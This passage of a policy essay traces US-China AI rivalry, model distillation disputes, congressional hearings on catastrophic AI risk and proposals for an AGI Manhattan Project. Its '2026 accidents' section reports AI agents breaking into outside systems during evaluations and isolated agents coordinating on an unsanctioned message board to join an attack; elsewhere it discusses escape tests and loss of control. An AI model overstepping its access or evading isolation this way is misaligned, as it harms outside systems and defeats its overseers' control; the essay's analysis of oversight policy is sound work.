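China is much further behind in computing power than in models. In a later essay for Foreign Affairs, Kahl wrote that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent. How much a lead of a few months in models matters depends on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage.

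### The distillation dispute

Washington's most specific recent complaint is that Chinese companies have copied American models through distillation. Axios reported that in April 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to do so. On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

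The agencies said the companies had sent requests through several channels to gain unauthorized access and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among developers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, which is a weaker charge than saying it gave the orders.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to the country's own efforts, as the Associated Press reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry has a point about the technique,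 which is legal and widely used, but in its statement the ministry did not address the charge that companies had disguised their access.

Chinese documents confirm that the practice is widespread. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other records. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. Government documents encouraged distillation but did not tell companies to copy American models.

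An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation can pass on selected skills but not everything a leading model can do, so it is better evidence that China can follow closely than that it is about to overtake. It also weakens the case for responding only by building faster, because each new American model that Chinese developers can query gives them better outputs to train on.

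The accusations concern conduct since 2024, so they cannot explain why Washington saw a race before then, but they show that officials had real grounds for complaint by 2026.

### What Beijing says it wants

The evidence that China's government is racing to AGI is much thinner. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the select committee in April 2026 that this was not Chinese policymakers' goal. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) said they wanted a general-purpose technology that would improve many industries and services. Both the 2017 plan that alarmed Washington and the newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices.

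According to Chan, China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The strongest language he quotes from the plan is a call for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on chips.

Spending also suggests that China is not making an all-out effort to build AGI first. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But Chan attributes China's approach partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so these figures can't show how much China would spend if it had more of both.

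Some Chinese companies do say they want AGI. Chan mentions DeepSeek and Alibaba, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. Beijing could decide to back them. A government's silence about AGI is also weak evidence of its intentions, since American officials did not mention AGI when they restricted chip sales in 2022.

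China's habit of publishing its best models is harder to reconcile with a race for a decisive advantage, because a government that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would have strong reason to keep its companies' work secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also finds that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. This could change, as Moolenaar and Garbarino cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

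Some of the China-competition coalition's own researchers now worry about industrial data rather than AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that Chinese factories using open models will generate valuable industrial data, which could give China an advantage even if the United States limits China's computing power for training. So the case for a real rivalry is strong, but it does not depend on the two countries competing for AGI.

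### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the "security dilemma." A state that fears attack arms itself, its neighbor responds by arming too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted a fight. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

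AI is particularly hard to classify as defensive or offensive because a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or help attackers exploit them. Scholars disagree about whether AI will make attacking easier. Some fear that it could find the submarines and mobile missiles that countries rely on to deter a nuclear attack, while James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would prevent this.

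The export controls of 2022, which officials justified mainly on military grounds, have already produced something like this spiral. According to Chan, those controls and the earlier measures against Huawei sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and pushed leaders to make chip independence a priority. Nvidia held at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese chips made up about 41 percent. Shortages of computing power also made distillation more attractive. American officials then treated distillation as a new threat, and in November 2026 the government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

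The rivalry framing is therefore partly self-confirming. An official who warned in 2022 that China would build an independent AI industry can now point to that industry, although the official's own policy helped create it. China's earlier plans also contributed, since it set out in 2014 to become a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the same could happen with AGI, because China may feel forced to race if Washington keeps insisting that one is under way.

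A realist could accept all this and still defend American policy. If neither government can verify what the other is doing, stopping alone is dangerous, even for a government that knows how the spiral began. On this reading, the security dilemma explains why Washington came to treat AGI as a contest, without anyone having been foolish or dishonest. But the dilemma also gives both governments a reason to seek ways to reassure each other, and treating AI as a race to be won makes that harder.

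### What the rivalry leaves unexplained

A real rivalry explains why Congress worried about Chinese AI, why officials restricted chips and why they wanted to protect American models from copying. It explains less well why dangers that do not depend on China got less attention. An American model could escape its developer's control even if China had no AI industry. The realist rule of preparing for an unlikely disaster applies to that danger too.

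The best realist reply is that safety rules might slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. That is a good reason to hesitate over strict licensing or a long pause, but it does little to justify neglecting less burdensome measures, such as government testing of new models.

If officials were simply responding to the facts, their policies should also have depended on how far behind China was, but they have used both a large lead and a shrinking one to argue for competing harder. In May 2026 President Trump cited America's lead as a reason not to sign an order on reviewing new models. In November Moolenaar and Garbarino cited the narrowing gap in calling for action against Chinese models. After finding that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model, they made "Build the American Alternative" one of their main recommendations, though people could strip the safeguards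 from an American open-weight model too.

Rivals can also work together on a danger they share. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident could have killed Americans. Kahl and Mitre want strict export controls on China, but they also want the two governments to share information about AI accidents and ways to keep AI under control. They take the rivalry as seriously as most people in Washington do, but they do not treat safety as a distraction from it.

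## Was there an alternative? Congress and catastrophic AI risk in 2023 and 2026

In 2023, senators of both parties considered licensing American AI companies, when few members of Congress had settled on a way of talking about AGI. If that effort could have succeeded, Washington was not bound to treat AGI as a contest with China. Strong evidence shows that people with power took licensing seriously, but it is much harder to find a small change in events that would have led them to adopt it.

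### The hearing with Sam Altman

On May 16, 2023, Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Thirteen senators attended, four of them from outside the subcommittee. Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke a license. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether it could copy itself and escape. Independent experts would audit the results. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the models of 2023 did not need such a system but that AGI would.

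Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a license, and wanted the same for AI. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said Congress had to create an agency because it could never keep up with technology by itself. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said industries usually capture the agencies meant to watch them, and asked why Congress should not just let injured people sue.

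China came up several times, but briefly, and hardly anyone argued that regulation would hand it the race. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. When Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Altman said it might slow American industry enough for China or someone else to move faster, but he still wanted one. Graham used China to argue for broader rules, telling Altman that no global arrangement would work unless it dealt with "the China part of it". Altman thought Washington could use its influence over the chip supply chain to set international safety standards. The Biden administration was already using that influence to keep a lead over China. Near the end, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, mentioned threats from adversaries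 but said, "We're not going to deal with them today".

But the senators asked mostly about elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children rather than catastrophe. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified in favor of an agency, remarked late in the hearing that they had hardly discussed long-term risk. So in May there was an opening to regulate AI, but not yet to treat AGI as a danger to every country.

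### Extinction on the agenda in July

That changed at the subcommittee's hearing on July 25. Blumenthal began with the public's fear of out-of-control AI, said the dangers might include human extinction, and called for an agency that would also fund research on countermeasures. The witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two eminent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*, an observer's post, called it surprising how much of the session dealt with existential risk.

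Amodei warned senators in 2023 that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Bengio wanted licenses for developers, and estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely. Russell proposed a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers three years later, senators had already heard a fairly exact description of the problem and a remedy for it.

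China was more prominent at the July hearing than in May, but the witnesses did not treat it as a reason to avoid regulation. In the transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei's first recommendation is to secure the supply chain for AI chips. He argued that a protected lead would give America "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. Hawley asked about Chinese components and a possible invasion of Taiwan, and called for decoupling from China. Bengio said, "We need to agree with China on these safety measures". Russell had visited China's main AGI laboratories a month earlier and thought people had slightly overstated the threat, because the Chinese were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. That view was reasonable in 2023, though it would not be now.

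Only five senators attended, although Blumenthal noted that many were traveling that day. The account Senator Hawley's office published the next day, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlighted Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. Hawley wanted to regulate AI, but perhaps not for the reasons Bengio and Russell had given. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, warned that if Congress didn't act quickly, it could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction".

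### A framework that included China

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law. Companies that built sophisticated models, or models for high-risk uses, would have to register with an independent oversight body, which would run a licensing system. People harmed by AI could sue. Hawley had doubted in May that an agency would work, so the senators had reached a compromise in four months.

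The framework had five parts, one of which CSET lists as "Defend National Security and International Competition". It called for export controls and sanctions to keep AI technology from adversaries, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The alternative that senators considered in 2023 was therefore compatible with treating China as a rival. The China-competition coalition would only have had to accept domestic rules alongside controls abroad, which makes this alternative more plausible than one in which Congress had stopped worrying about China.

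Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, as Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported. He and Hawley did not introduce one that year.

### The morning and afternoon of December 6

Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, invited executives, researchers and advocates to nine private "Insight Forums" between September and December. He did so because he thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. He organized the forums with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

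The last two forums took place on the same day, December 6, so they can be compared directly. The morning forum was about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios", and its guests disagreed about whether such scenarios deserved much attention. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon 2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng 2023) called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar 2023) objected to the idea that developers were building something godlike. Schumer told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than some public warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

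Schumer opened the afternoon forum on national security by discussing innovation and "competition with the Chinese government" (*Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, 2023).

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer said the morning's guests could agree that AI had both promise and risks, and that competition among open-source developers might help with safety under certain conditions. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), he said there was consensus in the afternoon that American leadership in AI strengthens national security and that keeping it requires more money for defense AI. Congress could act on the afternoon's conclusion in the next budget, but the morning had produced no proposal for a committee to vote on.

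### The roadmap and what followed

Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported that people in industry and government still hoped the forums would lead to significant legislation in 2024. In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published a roadmap instead of a bill. Their most concrete request was at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and innovation. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had proposed it in 2021 as part of the effort to stay ahead of China.

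The senators devoted only a short section to safeguards against AI's risks, and left the regular committees to decide when developers should have to test a model before releasing it. They also asked the committees to define AGI and estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, but put that request in the section on national security. Congress had first taken up the subject the previous year under privacy and consumer protection, and it now appeared alongside export controls and military AI.

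Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, tried harder to keep catastrophic risk on the agenda. In April 2024 he and three other senators, in a bipartisan group, proposed federal oversight of the largest models to prevent them from helping with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Developers would have needed a license to release such a model. In December the group introduced a bill to create a safety review office in the Commerce Department. They called it the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, so a proposal to regulate American companies now had a title about winning a race. The bill expired two weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired.

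A House task force on AI, led by California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, reported the same month. It advised Congress to regulate in small steps, mostly through the agencies that already supervise each industry, and said little about losing control of AI.

### Why the opening closed

Congress fails to regulate most new technology, so the lack of a law on catastrophic AI risk needs no special explanation. Senators at both 2023 hearings complained that they had done almost nothing about social media, and Congress had argued over a general privacy law for years. A licensing law would also have needed 60 votes in the Senate and the approval of a Republican House. Privacy had stayed on the agenda while its bills stalled, so the more interesting question is why AGI did not stay there as a shared danger.

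Part of the answer is that no committee was responsible for preventing an AI from escaping. In May 2023 many senators asked Altman about the aspects of AI that concerned their own committee or state. Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee, asked about elections. Coons, who chaired the subcommittee on intellectual property, announced hearings on patents and copyright. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about musicians. Alex Padilla of California had been going back and forth to another committee's hearing on AI in government. Schumer's forums drew attention to the subject for three months, but they kept it away from the committees that could have written a bill and voted on it.

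Still, no single committee handles China legislation either. The TikTok bill, for example, went through Energy and Commerce, which is not a China committee. Lacking its own committee hinders an issue much less when most members already agree on what the problem is.

Lobbying probably weakened the case for licensing. But the companies disagreed with each other about it from the start, as Altman and Montgomery did in May, and there is little public evidence that lobbyists shaped the Senate roadmap. Opponents also attacked safety advocates for their funding. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress, which let opponents present concern about catastrophe as one donor's project. The attacks may have reduced trust in the advocates somewhat, but Schumer still invited one of them, Bourgon, to the doomsday forum he held two months later.

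Congress's effort had mostly faded before the 2024 election. Blumenthal's deadline had passed almost a year earlier, and the roadmap appeared six months before the vote. The election then took power from the people most likely to try again. Democrats lost the Senate, so Schumer stopped being majority leader and Blumenthal lost his chairmanship, and the new president opposed regulation.

Throughout this period, members of Congress could agree more easily on China than on AI safety. They could fund research or restrict chips without settling whether AGI was possible, but a license for dangerous models made little sense to anyone who agreed with Ng. Congress passed the TikTok law three weeks before the roadmap appeared, which shows that it could act quickly that spring when the threat was Chinese. The ease of agreeing on China explains what replaced the safety agenda better than it explains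 why that agenda stalled. A licensing law was unlikely under almost any leadership. But if Blumenthal and Hawley had produced a bill in late 2023 and a committee had approved it, members would have had a text to amend and defend, and the debate over AGI might have remained about American laboratories as well as Chinese ones.

### The accidents of 2026

In 2023 nobody could point to an accident, and Blumenthal said Congress should act before the threats became real, which legislatures rarely do. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. By September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its own models broke into outside systems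 during tests. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with similar fears.

Congress responded quickly. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers by mid-September, though some were meant to help the industry grow (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Four proposals bear most directly on catastrophic risk.

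| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Kill switch bill | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a way for people to shut AI systems down |
| Frontier Act | Lori Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | Regulate frontier AI comprehensively |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department writes safety rules |

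Congress had passed none of them by early December. Transformer reported that month that Trahan's revised Frontier Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but would not set binding federal safety standards.

The sponsors' arguments mostly do not depend on China. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter to congressional leaders in which Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such systems could do to American computer networks. They added that the industry's own evaluations were not enough. Sanders and Casar mentioned other countries to seek their cooperation, and their bill would have the new department pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence. Even Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee,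 which was created to focus on rivalry with China, called for "an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His proposal was close to what Bengio had proposed in 2023.

The opponents held the offices that mattered most. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after Election Day. President Trump described AI as a race that America was winning and dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a hoax.

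Several of the sponsors had been working on AI since 2023 or 2024. Hawley and Blumenthal had written the licensing framework, and Obernolte and Lieu had led the cautious House task force. Their renewed efforts suggest that the lack of an accident had held Congress back. But the accidents were not enough to produce a law within five months. The Senate majority leader and the president had been open to regulation in 2023, when nothing had gone badly wrong. By 2026 a good deal had gone wrong, but the speaker and the president opposed regulation.

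The Hugging Face break-in could not have happened in the fall of 2023, when Schumer was looking for proposals, because the models of the time were not capable of it. Amodei told senators that July that attempts to turn chatbots into agents on the internet were not yet very effective. Imagining a different president or speaker in 2026 requires no change in the technology. The opening in 2026 therefore depended more on who held office than the one in 2023 did.

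### A committee for AI

Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House in November 2026, according to Solender. That month the Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, proposed a joint House and Senate committee to address the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. Either committee would give Congress the venue it lacked in 2023, with members whose standing depended on understanding AI rather than on opposing China.

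Congress could plausibly have created a permanent committee on AI in 2023. The House had just set up a select committee on China by a large bipartisan majority, and Schumer already believed the ordinary committees were inadequate, though he chose temporary forums instead. Even without the power to pass a bill, a permanent committee with staff and the power to call witnesses could have kept asking about loss of control after the forums ended.

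The House task force was devoted to AI and still recommended small steps, which is a reason for caution. Its work ended with its report, before any serious accident. A committee still meeting in July 2026 could have called OpenAI's executives within days to explain the break-in, and would have had three years of testimony about kill switches to draw on.

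## Proposals for an AGI Manhattan Project, 2024 to 2025

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund a national effort to build AGI before China did. Most of the China-competition coalition's earlier work on AI, such as restricting China's access to chips, made sense whether or not AGI arrived. A program to build AGI makes sense only to people who expect it fairly soon, so what happened to the proposal is good evidence of whether the coalition took up AGI specifically or only AI in general.

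### A forecast from San Francisco

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, online. He wrote that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected AI systems to take over AI research soon afterwards and produce superintelligence, which would give its owners a decisive military advantage. He also thought that American laboratories guarded their work very poorly. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

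He concluded that the government would have to step in. In a summary for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he wrote that no startup could handle superintelligence and that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. Companies would still do much of the work, roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin build aircraft for the Pentagon, but the laboratories would merge and officials would control the results. He also argued on safety grounds that a country with a secure lead could pause when a system looked dangerous, but not if its secrets had leaked.

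Forecast and advocacy are hard to separate in Aschenbrenner's essays, since a prediction that Washington will take over is also a reason to prepare for it. He soon had money at stake as well, because he founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Fortune (2025) attributed his rise partly to investors' appetite for AI and partly to a political climate in which AI was seen as an arms race with China. People close to Donald Trump read the essays, including his daughter Ivanka, who recommended them online that September.

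In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some of Trump's allies had drafted an executive order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. These projects were not specifically for building AGI and could go ahead even if it never came. The draft also called for a review of burdensome regulations and for industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The Post linked the draft to the America First Policy Institute, which said that it was not the institute's official position.

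### What the commission asked for

The USCC published its proposal two weeks after Trump won the election, as the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commissioners advised Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people would meet the first standard but not the second, so the program's managers could not have told from the definition when they had finished.

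One of the two powers the commissioners asked for was broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually appropriates money a year at a time, which gives little assurance to a company deciding whether to build a data center that will take years to pay for itself.

The other was a "DX" rating for goods that AI developers need. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can require suppliers to fill its orders before other customers' orders. DX is the higher of two ratings, and officials reserve it for a few programs, such as nuclear missile submarines. If a factory had orders for electrical transformers from a hospital, an Army base and the AGI program, a DX rating would put the program's order first, even if the other two had been waiting longer.

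The commissioners did not name a sum, an agency to run the program or any safety requirements. All twelve voted for the report, but they voted on it as a whole, and it also covered cheap online imports and Chinese biotechnology. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the commission's own research did not show this. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the report, draws on a February 2024 hearing that Helberg co-chaired. It describes China's 2017 AI plan and "AI+" initiative, and cites an estimate that state-led investment in chipmaking had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, but all of this evidence concerns AI or chips in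 general. Critics noticed that the report mentioned AGI only where it recommended the program.

The commissioners nevertheless judged that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and models. They cited Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who had said in April of that year that Chinese companies were at least two years behind. They also described Chinese censorship rules that require a company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives "safe" answers, and thought such controls might hold Chinese AI back. They also referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, which hurt their credibility with people who worked on AI.

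Critics compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles although it had only a handful. The comparison is a little harsh, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model much closer to the American leaders than most people in Washington had expected. But R1 did not show that the Chinese government had a program to build AGI.

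Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program and a former national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, made a more careful argument than Helberg did. He told Axios (2025) that when he proposed the idea to his colleagues, he urged them to assume that China could surprise them at any time. He did not want to wait until the intelligence agencies discovered that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. His argument does not depend on proof that China is racing to AGI, just as the 2012 case against Huawei did not depend on proof of spying.

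When Axios asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He acknowledged "risks along the way" that the country would have to confront, but his answer did not address whether either government could control AGI. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said complacency would worry him more than a lack of regulation.

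### How far the analogy holds

Kuiken told Axios that the government carried out both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program through contracts with industry. He was partly right, since DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium for the bomb, and charged its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plants and everything they produced, and an Army general, Leslie Groves, directed the work. In 2024 the most capable AI models belonged to private companies with customers and investors. The commission wanted to pay these companies, which would have left them with much more control than DuPont had.

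The original project was also secret. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, yet Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Nobody could hide an AGI program that way, because AI companies sell their models to the public, satellites can photograph large data centers, and the commission announced its plan in a public report that Chinese officials could read.

The biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and an AGI project is the goal. The physicists at Los Alamos knew what an atomic bomb had to do, and a single test in July 1945 proved they had built one. AGI has no agreed threshold, and hospitals and software companies would want it as much as armies would. Unlike a bomb, it might also do things its makers did not intend.

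Part of the history fits the analogy but is awkward for its supporters. The United States started the project largely because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany gave up any serious attempt to build one in 1942. American investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944, but the project continued. The American monopoly also proved short, since the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own bomb in 1949.

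### An objection from within the security camp

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to compete harder with China over AI, but the paper argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would make the United States less safe because China would respond before the project was finished.

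If the Americans kept control of a superintelligence, they could dominate China permanently, and if they lost control of it, Chinese people might die along with everyone else. China would therefore have good reason to stop the project. It could begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that sabotaged the training of new models, and in the extreme case bomb the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought any country that tried to get superintelligence for itself would face such threats. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

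They wanted Washington to use this standoff to deter China from its own bid. They also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and dangerous models from terrorists and rogue states, and to compete with China in making chips and using AI for defense. So they accepted the rivalry and most of the coalition's tools, and rejected only a rush to build superintelligence.

A serious weakness of their theory is that progress toward superintelligence is harder to detect than a nuclear attack. It takes place inside computers and may depend on a better algorithm that outsiders never see, so China could strike over a false alarm, or too late. Because the theory also applies to a private company that gets close to superintelligence, it is not really an objection to government ownership. It is strongest as an objection to a public declaration like the commission's, which would show a rival that the United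 States was trying to get there first.

### What Congress and the Energy Department did

Congress has not established or funded the program. The closest it came was ordering the Pentagon to create a steering committee on AGI, which has no budget of its own. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essays' forecasts against events up to May 2026. He found that the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, for such a project. Aschenbrenner's forecast was for 2027 or 2028, so he may still be right.

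Private money made an AGI Manhattan Project look less necessary. On his second day in office, Trump appeared with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers. Some of Trump's officials also doubted that AGI was close.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI for science, by executive order on November 24, 2025. He compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and put it under the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that grew out of the original. Unlike the program the commission wanted, it is not aimed at AGI, which the order does not mention. Trump told the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in a single platform, and to train models there for work on subjects such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. Officials had 60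 days to list at least 20 problems and 270 days to show that the platform could help with one of them.

The order did not come with money either, since only Congress can provide it. In July 2025 Congress had appropriated $150 million for the department to prepare scientific data for AI models. That December the department announced more than $320 million of investments in the mission, less than a thousandth of what Stargate's backers had promised. It also signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The mission is not meant to produce AGI, though it could help somebody reach it, because AI agents that can run experiments might also speed up AI research.

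### What the commission did next

The commission soon turned from AGI to quantum computing. Helberg left for a post in Trump's State Department. None of the twelve chapters in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) is about AI. Its introduction lists AI and quantum computing among the "over-the-horizon technologies" that China was funding heavily. The commissioners' new national goal was for the United States to be "quantum first" by 2030 in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Commissioners who have to produce recommendations every November will naturally look for new ones, so one year without AGI is weak evidence that they had lost interest in it.

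In March 2026, a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission staff paper undercut the claim that China was racing to build AGI. Its author, Ngor Luong, had testified at the 2024 hearing as a CSET researcher before the commission hired her. She explained that translators often render a Chinese term for "general AI" as AGI, but Chinese officials use the term for broadly capable systems that serve goals such as higher factory output, not for a machine that equals the human mind. Readers who relied on translations could therefore easily mistake an industrial policy for a race to AGI.

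The commissioners returned to AI in the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), with one chapter on data and another on the technology behind AI, from chips to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), they proposed security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. It also reported that they wanted companies selling advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity that America needs. Its summary mentions no AGI program. Kuiken, by then the vice chair, had said in August that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).

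### How deep the absorption went

Congress's failure to act on the AGI recommendation is weak evidence by itself, because nearly all the bills on China that its own members introduce fail too. Stronger evidence is that the commission turned to other subjects while the coalition kept producing measures against Chinese chips, models and data. In November 2026 the House committees on homeland security and on China published a joint report that grouped its recommendations under five headings, none of which mentions AGI. The headings cover matters such as finding out where Americans use Chinese models and punishing companies that copy American models.

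The AGI program showed two of the three signs of absorption, the venue and the argument. But the coalition's usual tools, such as export controls and product bans, were of little use for building something new. Congress would have had to appropriate large sums every year for a machine that many members did not expect to see built.

The proposal may also have failed partly because American companies were already racing to AGI with their own money, which gave the coalition what it wanted for free. But members who really expected AGI to decide the contest would still have worried, as Aschenbrenner did, about how well those companies protected their models and who would control the result. Before the accidents of 2026, Congress did little about either problem beyond asking the NSA for security guidance and the Pentagon for a study.

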